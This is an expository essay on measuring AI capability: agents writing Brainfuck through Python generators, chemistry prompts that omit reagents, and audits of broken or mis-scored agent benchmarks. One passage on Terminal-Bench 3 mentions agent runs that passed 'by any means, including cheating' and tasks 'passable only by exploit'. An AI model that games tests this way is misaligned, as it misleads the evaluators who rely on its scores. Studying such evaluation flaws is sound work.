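Adding two integers shows why it helps. Brainfuck reads its input one character at a time, so "5" arrives as the character code 53. A cell can only hold a number from 0 to 255, so a sum such as 999 + 1 needs several cells, one for each decimal digit and another for the sign. Whoever writes the program has to track what every cell holds and where the pointer is. One missing ">" makes the instructions after it act on the wrong cells.

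A Python program can do this bookkeeping. Here is a much simplified version of what the agents wrote:

```python
code, at = "", 0          # the Brainfuck so far, and the pointer's position

def go(cell):
    global code, at
    code += ">" * (cell - at) + "<" * (at - cell)
    at = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    global code
    go(source); code += "[-"
    go(target); code += "+"
    go(source); code += "]"

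add_into(0, 3)
print(code)               # prints [->>>+<<<]
```

The last line prints a Brainfuck loop that subtracts one from cell 0, moves three cells right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until cell 0 is zero. This adds the contents of cell 0 to cell 3. Once `add_into` works, the agent can use it for any pair of cells without counting arrows again, and can build multiplication or decimal printing on top of it.

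Opus 4.6 wrote its first few Brainfuck programs by hand. Its first submission for the addition problem, a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator, which produced a program of 24,500 characters that passed all six tests. It reused the generator's functions for the rest of the session. GPT-5.4 xhigh came up with a similar design, with named cells and a record of the pointer's position.

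For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line generator before it attempted the first problem. This may be the only sensible way to write Whitespace, since ordinary text editing tends to corrupt a program made of invisible characters. The prompted models added English introductions and formatting marks even when Sharma and Chopra told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The paper describes the interpreter as ignoring visible characters in one appendix and as rejecting them in another. If it rejected them, strict scoring partly explains the models' score of zero, though they weren't producing valid programs in any case.

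### Why eight attempts missed it

Sharma and Chopra were wrong to infer that no choice of worked examples could have raised the scores in three languages just because those scores stayed at zero over eight attempts.

If 640 attempts, eight at each of 80 problems, were independent and all failed, the Wilson interval would put the true success rate below 0.6%. But as with the shirt-folding robot, that limit holds only for the procedure tested. Every attempt started from the same prompt and had to produce a finished program without running it, so whatever made the first attempt fail was still present in the other seven.

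A rough calculation shows how an able model could score zero this way. Suppose a model has to write out the 24,500-character addition program by hand, gets each character right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the program. The chance of a correct program is

0.999^24,500 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or about two in a hundred billion. Eight attempts raise it to about two in ten billion. Shorter programs exist and some mistakes are harmless, so the real odds are better than this, but the evaluator would see zero after eight attempts and probably after eight thousand. With a generator, the model writes each operation once, and when the output is wrong it can find the mistake and correct it.

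The follow-up tested four of the five languages, so it included at least two of the three that had stayed at zero. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at least 79 of the 80 problems in each.

### What made the difference

Sharma and colleagues banned the generators to find out how much they mattered. In Brainfuck, the number of problems Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 to 27 when it had to write the language directly, and the number GPT-5.4 xhigh solved fell from 79 to 29. Both models' results also dropped sharply in Befunge-98.

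To enforce the ban, the researchers also took away the agents' command line, so the drop reflects the loss of both the generators and the command line's other uses. Still, the score of 29 under the ban is well above the 5 problems solved in the best prompted test. If both tests used the same model, GPT-5.4 xhigh gained 74 problems overall in Brainfuck, 24 without generators and another 50 with them. The first 24 might come from more chances to revise, the extra submissions or the different instructions, and the study doesn't separate these.

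The language of the generator hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79 Brainfuck problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, and Opus solved 64, 63 and 55. The software around the model also made little difference: when the researchers moved both models to another coding tool, OpenCode, each solved one or two fewer problems.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents simply hadn't thought of writing a generator. They gave three of them detailed written advice, drawn mainly from Opus's work, which told them to use Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable functions, and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In a second condition, the agents also got a library of working Python functions for Brainfuck, including decimal arithmetic and printing, but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems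 each agent solved.

| Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice barely helped Sonnet, but the library raised its score to that of Opus working alone. Sonnet could evidently use the library to solve dozens of problems but couldn't build it, or at least didn't in these sessions.

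Whether Sonnet's score of 12 understates its capability is debatable, because the library contains no answers but supplies the digit-by-digit arithmetic, which is much of the work in these problems. Sonnet's capability in Brainfuck is at least 64 of 80 if the budget includes a library like this, but 12 is the best figure available if Sonnet has to write everything itself. The case is clearer for GPT-5.4 xhigh, which built its own tools during the test.

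More chances to run programs helped only some agents. The researchers capped the number of runs per problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no cap. Opus improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near zero in both languages however many runs it had. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, so greater token use didn't explain its lead. Opus used fewer tokens because each new problem required few once it had a reusable method.

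### Agents for which the low score was about right

The average agent score over the four languages ranged from 99.7% for GPT-5.4 xhigh to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi was also in the prompted tests, which allows a comparison of the two procedures, with the same doubt about model versions. Its best prompted results were 0 problems solved in Brainfuck, 2 in Befunge-98 and 1 in Shakespeare, and as an agent it solved 4, 5 and 2 respectively. Kimi's prompted scores in these languages were close to what it could do even with a workspace, so a low prompted score does not always hide a large ability.

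The results differed in Whitespace, where Kimi went from solving 0 problems to 25, and Haiku, which solved only 4 in Brainfuck, solved 65. So the amount of hidden ability depends on the language as well as the model.

The weaker models might still do better with further training, which can count toward capability as defined here and which Sharma and colleagues didn't try. But Haiku had tools, unlimited runs, good advice and a working library, and still solved only 7 Brainfuck problems. That is much stronger evidence of a real limit than its failure to write a correct program unaided would have been.

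Scores on ordinary programming tests wouldn't have predicted which models could do more in rare languages than their prompted scores showed. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in Python projects, all six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi, at 76.8%, was only slightly behind GPT-5.4 xhigh, at 78.2%. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a prompted score in a rare language.

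### Whether a generator counts

One might object that the agents didn't do the task. The benchmark tests whether a model can write Brainfuck, but GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote Python, which it already knew very well. On this view, the 98.8% measures its skill in Python, and the low prompted score accurately measured its skill in Brainfuck.

This has some merit, because the original aim was to test whether models can apply their understanding of programming to an unfamiliar language, and a generator lets them do much of the work in a familiar one. Banning generators also made a large difference, with a score of 29 out of 80 instead of 79. The lower score is more informative for someone who needs a model to read and repair Brainfuck by hand.

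Python supplies no knowledge of Brainfuck, so to write `add_into`, a model has to understand what each of the eight commands does and how a loop behaves. If it gets this wrong, the output fails. The generator handles the counting and tracking, which people also leave to software when they can. Most Brainfuck failures in the original test were valid programs that gave the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to poor algorithmic reasoning, but models that had solved the same problems in Python didn't lack the algorithms. It seems more likely that they lost track of the cells.

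The objection also doesn't apply to all the results. In Shakespeare, where a program is more or less English text, the strong agents mostly wrote the language directly, and GPT-5.4 xhigh still went from 2.5% to 100%. Even in Brainfuck, it solved 29 problems, or 36%, without a generator, about six times the best prompted score.

So the disagreement is mostly about the budget. GPT-5.4 xhigh's capability is at least about 36% for writing Brainfuck directly and close to 99% for producing working Brainfuck by any means. A customer who needs a working program will usually want the second figure, as will someone assessing whether a model could produce something dangerous. The prompted score of 6.2% is far too low for either purpose.

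## Chemical reactions with unrecorded reagents

In the Brainfuck tests, the models had a guide to the language and a full description of each problem, but other tests omit inputs. One chemistry test requires models to predict what a reaction produces, often without listing the chemical that makes the reaction happen.

### Predicting the product of a reaction

A chemist puts starting materials in a flask and adds other chemicals, and some of the molecules turn into a product. In forward reaction prediction, a model predicts the main product from a list of what went into the flask. Good predictions would help chemists check a planned route to a new drug before trying it in the laboratory.

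The models read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Acetone is written CC(=O)C, which means three carbon atoms in a row with an oxygen atom double-bonded to the middle one. Sodium borohydride turns acetone into isopropyl alcohol, CC(O)C. In this field, sodium borohydride counts as a reagent, a chemical that contributes no atoms to the product (ignoring hydrogen, which SMILES mostly leaves out).

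The reagent can determine the product. Heating acetone, written "CC(=O)C" in SMILES notation, with hydrazine and a strong base removes the oxygen and leaves propane, "CCC". With no reagent, acetone remains unchanged. A model that receives only "CC(=O)C" lacks the information to predict which of these happened.

The scorer compares the model's answer with the product recorded in a patent. One molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so a program first converts both to a standard form, and the results must then match exactly.

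### What patent records leave out

Most public reaction data comes from USPTO, a collection of reactions that software extracted from the text of US patents. *CompleteRXN* (Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues, 2026) checked how many of these records are balanced, meaning that the same atoms appear before and after the reaction. About 4.8% of the full collection is balanced, and the share is below 10% in commonly used subsets. The average record is missing 8.9 atoms.

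These figures make the records look worse for product prediction than they are. The most common gap is a missing byproduct, such as water, which patents often don't mention and the model doesn't have to predict. Other records lack one of the starting materials or list molecules that played no part in the reaction. But a balanced record can still be incomplete, because a catalyst comes out of a reaction unchanged, so omitting it doesn't affect the balance.

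The gaps also depend on the type of reaction. Vogel and colleagues looked at reaction templates, which describe exactly which bonds change, in a labelled subset of the data. The records were consistently unbalanced for 96.1% of the templates, all balanced for 3.0%, and mixed for 0.9%. Such gaps can make a model fail almost a whole class of reactions for the same reason, whereas random gaps would lower its score a little on every type.

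Earlier work had found problems in patent data. Griffiths, Schwaller and Lee (2021), in *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences*, pointed to reactions in which atoms appear or vanish, partly because software had misread drawings of molecules. They also noted that chemists mostly publish reactions that worked, so a model trained on the literature learns that mixing chemicals always produces something new. Joung, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Major Product Prediction*, found that some records of ester hydrolysis, in which water splits a molecule, listed no source of water.

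*Transformer Performance for Chemical Reactions* (Jaume-Santero, Bornet and colleagues, 2023) notes that USPTO-50k, a popular subset of about 50,000 reactions, leaves out reagents as a rule. The dataset keeps only the molecules that contribute atoms to the product. Of acetone and sodium borohydride, it would keep only acetone.

### Three leading models on 5,000 reactions

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran et al., October 2026) reports three leading models' scores on the 5,000 test reactions in USPTO-50k. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.0% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 57.4%. Each model had one attempt per reaction and no worked examples. Kimi K3 ran at a low reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra at its default, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to Kimi.

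Each prompt listed the first molecule in the record as the starting material and any others as reagents, although the others were also starting materials. If the record held only one molecule, the prompt read "No reagents". This was the case for 1,439 of the 5,000 prompts, most of them for reductions, oxidations or deprotections. A reduction typically adds hydrogen or removes oxygen, and an oxidation does the opposite. A deprotection removes a protecting group, which is a group of atoms added temporarily to keep part of a molecule from reacting.

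| Class | Test reactions | Prompts with "No reagents" | GPT-6 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | 457 | 450 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 41.1% |
| Oxidations | 55 | 55 | 0% | 1.8% | 38.2% |
| Deprotections | 824 | 702 | 13.8% | 22.9% | 81.3% |

When GPT-6 was wrong, it usually answered that nothing reacts. It returned an input molecule unchanged in 440 of its 445 wrong answers on reductions, all 55 on oxidations and 687 of 710 on deprotections. These 1,182 answers make up almost two-thirds of its errors on the whole test. Kimi K3 did much the same. Opus 5 returned an input unchanged in only 11 of its 457 wrong answers in these classes, and proposed some change to the molecule in the rest.

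### The gap without the three classes

The following calculation is not in the paper by Aneesh and colleagues, but it uses only their published counts and percentages. The three classes contain 457 + 55 + 824 = 1,336 reactions. GPT-6 solved 12 + 0 + 114 = 126 of them and Opus 5 solved 188 + 21 + 670 = 879. On the full test they solved 3,150 and 3,935. On the other 3,664 reactions, their success rates were therefore

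GPT-6: (3,150 − 126) / 3,664 ≈ 82.5%

Opus 5: (3,935 − 879) / 3,664 ≈ 83.4%

The gap between them shrinks from 15.7 points to about one.

Any model's score would rise if its worst classes were removed, so the result is meaningful only if there is an independent reason to remove them. Here, the reason is that 1,207 of the 1,336 prompts in these classes listed "No reagents". The split is still rough, because another 232 prompts with "No reagents" fall in other classes. Many of these are probably among the 184 reactions that the researchers' software couldn't classify, most of which start from a single molecule. GPT-6 scored 16.8% on that group and Opus 5 scored 54.9%. Without that group, GPT-6 scores slightly higher than Opus 5, at about 86% to 85%.

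Kimi K3 scores about 72.8% outside the three classes, still roughly ten points behind the other two models. Missing reagents therefore explain nearly all of the gap between GPT-6 and Opus 5 but only part of Kimi K3's gap with them.

### Rare reactions and missing reagents

Some reaction classes in USPTO-50k are rare, some usually lack their reagent, and oxidations have both problems. The dataset can therefore be used to compare the effects of scarcity and missing inputs. In the table below, an acylation attaches a group built around a carbon-oxygen double bond, a protection adds a protecting group, and heterocycle formation builds a ring that includes an atom other than carbon. The second column shows how many of the 40,000 training reactions belong to each class.

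| Class | Training reactions | Molecules in the prompt | GPT-6 | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acylations | 8,733 | Mostly all that matter | 92.3% | 90.3% | 82.7% |
| Protections | 977 | Mostly all that matter | 91.0% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Heterocycle formation | 885 | Mostly all that matter | 75.7% | 69.9% | 44.7% |
| Reductions | 3,542 | Reagent missing | 2.6% | 41.1% | 2.6% |
| Oxidations | 445 | Reagent missing | 0% | 38.2% | 1.8% |

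Acylations are nine times as common as protections, yet GPT-6 scores only about a point higher on them. It scores about 90 points lower on reductions than on acylations. Reductions are more common than protections, but their reagents are not recorded. The lower scores on heterocycle formation could be due to rarity, but these reactions may also be harder, because building a ring often takes several changes at once.

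Models score about as well on oxidations, which are rare and have unrecorded reagents, as on reductions. This comparison can't rule out an added effect of rarity, because GPT-6 was already near zero on reductions and 55 oxidations are too few to measure a small difference. The 95% Wilson interval for Opus 5's 38.2% on oxidations runs from about 27% to 51%.

The counts are also only a proxy for what GPT-6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 saw in training. *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models* (Sabanza Gil, Bran and colleagues, 2023) notes that patents mostly describe well-established industrial reactions. General language models probably also learned from textbooks and journals. Oxidations, for example, make up about 1% of USPTO-50k, but every introductory organic chemistry course covers them.

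Other experiments do find that scarcity lowers scores in chemistry. Sabanza Gil and colleagues trained the Molecular Transformer, a specialised reaction model, and tested it on products heavier than any in its training data. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7%, although a molecule's size usually has little effect on which of its parts react. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025) tested language models on the reverse task, working out starting materials from a product, and found that all of them consistently failed on a few reaction classes with little data.

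A missing input, such as a reagent, lowers the score mainly when the remaining inputs don't point to the answer. Many acylations join a carboxylic acid to an amine. On their own, the two only form a salt, so the chemist adds a coupling agent, which USPTO-50k also omits. Models still get about nine in ten acylations right, because an acid next to an amine strongly suggests the product. But a reduction prompt with one molecule and "No reagents" suggests that nothing happened.

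### Wrong answers or reasonable ones

Aneesh and colleagues describe Kimi K3's "no reaction" answers as errors by the model, not a product of the scoring. To check whether the scorer was rejecting correct molecules written in an unusual form, they rescored every model with looser matching that ignored salts, the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, and the position of mobile hydrogen atoms. Kimi's accuracy rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% on reductions and didn't change on oxidations.

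However, looser matching cannot test whether the prompt contained enough information. In their discussion of limitations, the same researchers write that models without training on the dataset "are penalized for declining to infer a missing reagent". On this view, GPT-6 gave a sensible answer to the prompt, since most ketones remain unchanged without a reagent. The prompt falsely stated that there was no reagent, rather than leaving it blank.

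The best counterargument is Opus 5's performance. The prompt asked for the most likely product of "the chemical reaction", which implies that one took place. Opus 5 worked out or guessed which reaction it was, and got 81.3% of deprotections and 41.1% of reductions right. GPT-6 could have done the same, and a user with incomplete notes might well prefer a model that does. USPTO-50k is public, so Opus 5 may have seen some of these reactions in training, but so may GPT-6.

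Both readings can be right because they concern different abilities. The low scores are good evidence that GPT-6 doesn't fill in missing reagents when given this prompt, but weak evidence that it doesn't know how reductions work, since a model with perfect knowledge of chemistry might also answer that nothing happens. GPT-6 probably knows what sodium borohydride does to a ketone, given that it predicts 92% of acylations and 76% of heterocycle formations, but that is an inference from other reaction classes. Even if listing the reagent turned all 1,182 of its "no reaction" answers into correct ones, its overall score would rise only to about 87%.

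### What models learn from the records

The main aim of Aneesh and colleagues was to train smaller models to predict reactions. They started from two models by the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, and called the trained versions Resonance. The training had three stages:

- Kimi K3 received each of the 40,000 training reactions together with its recorded product and wrote an explanation. The smaller model then trained on the explanations and products.
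- The smaller model attempted every training reaction eight times and trained mostly on its own correct answers.
- It then trained on pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, to make the right one more likely.

| Accuracy on the test | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance-8B | 1.2% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Resonance-27B | 26.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

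The larger model's starting score of 26.3% understated what it could already do. It finished its reasoning within the length limit in only 41% of responses, and 54% of those were correct. So part of what it learned in the first stage was to keep its reasoning short.

The later stages mostly made the smaller model more reliable. In a separate test with nine attempts per reaction, its first-attempt success rate rose from 28.7% after stage 1 to 41.6% after stage 3, while the share of reactions it solved at least once rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%. It almost never solved reactions that form a heterocycle, even in nine attempts. The larger model reached 42.7% on those reactions after stage 1, with the same explanations. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the original Qwen3-8B, not the explanations, limited what the smaller model could learn.

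The test procedure still had a large effect on the smaller model's score. The scorer accepted answers even when the model hadn't marked the end of its reasoning, and a stricter rule would have lowered the final score from 42.8% to 34.9%. Asking the model to think longer didn't help. Telling the final version that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its score by 9.2 points compared with neutrally asking it to review the answer.

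On reductions, Kimi K3 scored 2.6%, while the two models it taught, Resonance-8B and Resonance-27B, scored 43.8% and 65.4%. Kimi K3 could explain these reactions well when given the product, so it had some knowledge of them, although explaining a known result is easier than predicting it.

The students had also learned how the dataset records reactions. In USPTO-50k, a single molecule listed with "No reagents" almost always means a chemist added something the record omits. A model that has learned this won't answer that nothing happened, and Resonance-8B returned an input molecule unchanged in only 6 of its 257 wrong answers on reductions. It still had to predict which part of the molecule changed and how, and most of its wrong answers gave some other incorrect product. The higher scores therefore reflect some chemistry as well as familiarity with the records.

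Resonance-27B leads Kimi K3 by 22.2 points on the full test, but by only 9.4 points outside the three classes. The same arithmetic as before puts their scores there at about 82.2% and 72.8%.

Familiarity with incomplete records can even raise a model's score for predictions that make no chemical sense. A Suzuki coupling uses a palladium catalyst to join two pieces of carbon skeleton. Joung and colleagues tested three models, trained to predict products directly from starting materials, on patent records of Suzuki couplings that listed no palladium. Depending on the type of coupling, one model still predicted the recorded product in 82% to 85% of cases, another in 57% to 65%, and the third in 25% to 31%.

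They had also trained versions of these models to predict each step of a reaction. One could only rearrange the atoms in its input, so it couldn't add the missing palladium and never reached the recorded product. Another sometimes reached it by adding palladium that wasn't in the input. Joung and colleagues argue that predicting these products without palladium is "not necessarily a positive result", but a benchmark built from the records would score it as correct.

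Averages over all reactions can hide how much a missing reagent matters. Jaume-Santero and colleagues trained the same type of model with and without reagents on USPTO-MIT, a patent dataset of about 480,000 reactions. Accuracy was about 88% with reagents and 84% to 85% without. The small difference is consistent with the view in *A Generative Model For Electron Paths* (Bradshaw, Kusner and colleagues, 2018) that the starting materials alone are often enough to predict the product. But the models without reagents had trained on records with the same gaps as the test, and GPT-6 had not. An average loss of three or four points could also include a much larger loss on reductions.

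### Inputs that hint at the answer

How a dataset presents its inputs can also make a test too easy. Many tests tell the model which molecules are starting materials and which are reagents. By the field's definition, a reagent contributes no atoms to the product, so sorting the molecules requires already knowing the product, which Griffiths and colleagues call circular. A chemist mixing chemicals together for the first time would not have these labels.

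The labels raise scores because they narrow the possible products. Griffiths and colleagues cite earlier work in which the labels added 6% to a model's accuracy. *State-of-the-Art Augmented NLP Transformer Models for Direct and Single-Step Retrosynthesis* (Tetko, Karpov and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller effect on USPTO-MIT. The Molecular Transformer scored 90.4% with reagents marked and 88.6% with all the molecules mixed together, and the researchers' own model scored 92.0% and 90.6%. They write that the separation "did provide a hint" about where the reaction takes place.

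Griffiths and colleagues recommended testing only without the labels, but researchers still report results both with and without them, as *Augmenting Molecular Language Models with Local n-gram Memory* (2026) does. Reporting both at least shows how much the hint from the labels improves the results.

USPTO-50k contains a stronger hint of the same kind, because nearly every molecule in a prompt ends up in the product. A real list of what went into the flask would include solvents, catalysts and other chemicals, and the model would have to work out which ones matter. Leaving them out probably makes acylations easier, but it makes reductions nearly impossible for a model that takes "No reagents" literally. So GPT-6's 92.3% on acylations may overestimate how well it would do with a full list, and its 2.6% on reductions is probably an underestimate. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel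 out.

### Testing again with the reagents restored

Aneesh and colleagues suggest testing models on data that records full reaction conditions. The most direct test would use the same reductions, oxidations and deprotections with and without their reagents listed. If GPT-6's accuracy on reductions rose from 2.6% to near its 82.5% on other classes, the missing reagent would explain most of the failures. If it stayed low, GPT-6 would have a real weakness in this kind of chemistry.

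An easier test would keep the same records and replace "No reagents" with "reagents not recorded". The new wording gives no information about the particular reaction, so a large improvement would mean that GPT-6 could already infer many of the products but had interpreted "No reagents" literally. Aneesh and colleagues tried only one wording with the three leading models.

Software can fill in many of the missing reagents. According to *From What to Why* (2025), Andronov and colleagues showed in 2023 that doing so in USPTO records improved models that predict products. Vogel and colleagues' model correctly completes 99.3% of reactions on a random split of their own benchmark, but on the rest of USPTO, which is messier, it produced a balanced reaction for only 49% of records.

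Such software also uses the recorded product to work out what is missing, so it could choose a reagent because that reagent fits the product. This would bring back the circularity that Griffiths and colleagues criticised. Copying the reagents from the original patent text would be slower but would largely avoid this problem.

The new test should also include mixtures that really don't react. USPTO-50k contains almost none, so always predicting a change doesn't lower a model's score there. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that chemists share their electronic laboratory notebooks, which also record failed experiments.

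## Agent tasks that are underspecified, broken or wrongly scored

Software agents can also fail because of missing information, much as GPT-6 did when the chemistry prompts left out reagents. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of an agent task: the instruction, the environment the agent works in, a reference solution by the task's author, the tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processing power. A fault in any of them can cause good work to be recorded as a failure.

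### How a task can fail a capable agent

Tests often check something the instruction never mentions. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, the tests for a database task called query-optimize required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but the original instruction didn't. Another task asks the agent to set up Windows 3.11 in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, so that other programs can send it keystrokes. The tests try only one connection, at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that the emulator offers many valid ways to send keystrokes, and nothing in the instruction suggests that one.

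The environment may also lack something the task needs. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, an agent searching for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, and another returned a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

A reference solution can stop working after the benchmark's release. A protein task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 relied on a public database that later began returning "X" for some of the protein's amino acids, which broke the reference solution. An answer key can also be wrong from the start. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, is what kind of place a painting was made for. The painting is a fresco by Fra Angelico in a Florentine convent, but the listed answer is "royal palace".

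Finally, the scorer may accept only one form of a correct answer. In WebArena, where agents use working copies of shops, forums and other sites, one agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the scorer compared its answer with a fixed text and marked it as failed. This is a false failure rather than a broken task like the battery one.

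### Checking 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often such faults occur. They checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures to see whether the agent had really failed.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed each run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and labelled it a real failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people, who didn't see the models' labels, then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure, and 30 runs on which they had agreed. For these 104 runs, the researchers used the label that both human groups gave, or a majority vote where the groups disagreed. For the other 46, they used the label that both models had given.

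Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Of these, 16 were false failures (10.7% of the 150) and 7 were broken tasks (4.7%). In the table, VisualWebArena has web tasks that involve images, and WorkArena has office tasks in the business software ServiceNow.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
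| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

All five faults in AssistantBench were broken tasks, which is unsurprising for a benchmark that depends on live websites. The audit found no faults in WorkArena, but the Wilson interval for zero out of 24 extends to 13.8%, so the audit can't show that WorkArena's scorer is reliable.

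The four reviewers disagreed widely about how many recorded failures were wrong. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, Claude Sonnet put the share at 7.7%, GPT-5.5 and one human group each put it at 13.5%, and the other human group put it at 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every run on which the models had disagreed. Still, the interval of 10.4% to 22.0% covers only sampling error, not disagreement between reviewers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

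The number of false failures found also depends on whether the reviewers have screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit that uses only text records could therefore miss many of the scorer's mistakes.

However, most of the recorded failures were real. The agent was at fault in 122 of the 150 runs, according to the final labels. In one of those 122 runs, an agent in WorkArena clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

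### Tasks that no agent has passed

Benchmark designers who keep the tasks that models fail may also keep broken ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. On 125 of the tasks, no agent had passed honestly.

The record includes runs of the reference solutions and runs in which agents could pass by any means, including cheating. The researchers applied the following rules in order and gave each task the first label that fitted.

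| Rule | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns cause at least half of the failed attempts | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| There is firm evidence that a trick can defeat the tests | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| The reference solution ran at least once and always passed | Candidate for real difficulty | 78 |
| None of the above | Unproven solvability | 21 |

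Two of the tasks have scores of 0% for very different reasons. Agents made 33 attempts at iron-codex, and half of the failed attempts used more than 275,000 output tokens. The reference solution passed, so the task looks hard. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any substantial work, so that score does not measure the agents' ability.

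The label "candidate for real difficulty" is weak. For 53 of the 78 candidates, the reference solution had run only once, and requiring at least two successful runs would leave 25. A working reference solution also doesn't show that the task states every requirement, because the task's author knows what the tests check. For example, the author's solution to the Windows 3.11 task used the same connection that the tests tried.

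To find a task's unstated requirements, someone who doesn't know the answer has to attempt it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used this method to repair a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. In one task, two agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After one engineer corrected such an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The researchers kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has two people complete each task before its release, and separately checks whether the scorer scores correct work too low.

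A low pass rate alone doesn't show whether a task is hard or faulty. Among the tasks proposed for Terminal-Bench 3 that reviewers rejected, agents passed the ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and the broken or erratic ones 18% of the time.

### Automated auditing

Reviewing every task by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues built an agent, Auto Benchmark Audit, to do it. It uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read a task's instruction, environment, tests and reference solution. In a fuller mode, it also reads records of earlier attempts.

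The auditor separates an agent's error from a fault in the task by imagining that five competent developers are given only the instruction. If most would write solutions that fail the tests, the task is at fault. The agent is at fault if it ignored a clear requirement, made a programming mistake or didn't know a standard technique. An incomplete solution counts against the task only if the tests required the missing part and the instruction didn't.

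The auditor then grades the fault as minor if a competent developer could fill the gap with some work, such as reading the project's history, and major if no amount of expertise would help. A clear but very difficult task counts as having no fault.

Wang and colleagues compared an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, made with the slightly older Opus 4.6, with 21 problems the benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed. The audit found 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. It caught the hidden connection in the Windows task but missed the hidden requirement in query-optimize. Of its findings, 58% fully matched one of the maintainers' fixes, although some of the others may have been real problems the maintainers had overlooked.

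People also checked samples of the auditor's major findings. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 findings from 12 benchmarks, where the auditor had not seen any attempts, and confirmed 92% of 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, where it had read records of attempts. Buchanan and colleagues report similar accuracy for their own auditing system, which found 71% of the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while 57% of the tasks it flagged were faulty. That comparison is less independent because their system had helped choose the repairs. At these error rates, a flag is a good reason for a person to review a task, but not to delete it without review. Auditing is affordable, at about $0.60 per task with Wang and colleagues' system.

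A check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks found major faults in 25.7%. Some of these faults make a test too easy, so 25.7% is not the share of tasks that understate what models can do. In one task, for example, the agent has to name three researchers, but the scorer checks only two of the names.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on all five benchmarks for which Wang and colleagues had detailed results. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% without the tasks that had major faults, and to 90.8% without any flagged tasks. The 90.8% figure is probably too high, since an able agent could have worked around the minor faults with some effort, and removing those tasks makes the test easier.

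### Correcting a reported score

An evaluator can use an audit of a sample of failures to correct the success rate. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks and has a reported success rate S, which gives SN passes and (1 − S)N failures. Let f be the share of these failures that are false, and b the share that come from broken tasks.

The false failures should have been passes, so (1 − S)fN must be added to the passes. Nobody could have passed the broken tasks, so (1 − S)bN must come off the total number of tasks. Dividing the new number of passes by the new total, and cancelling N, gives

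corrected rate = (S + (1 − S)f) / (1 − (1 − S)b)

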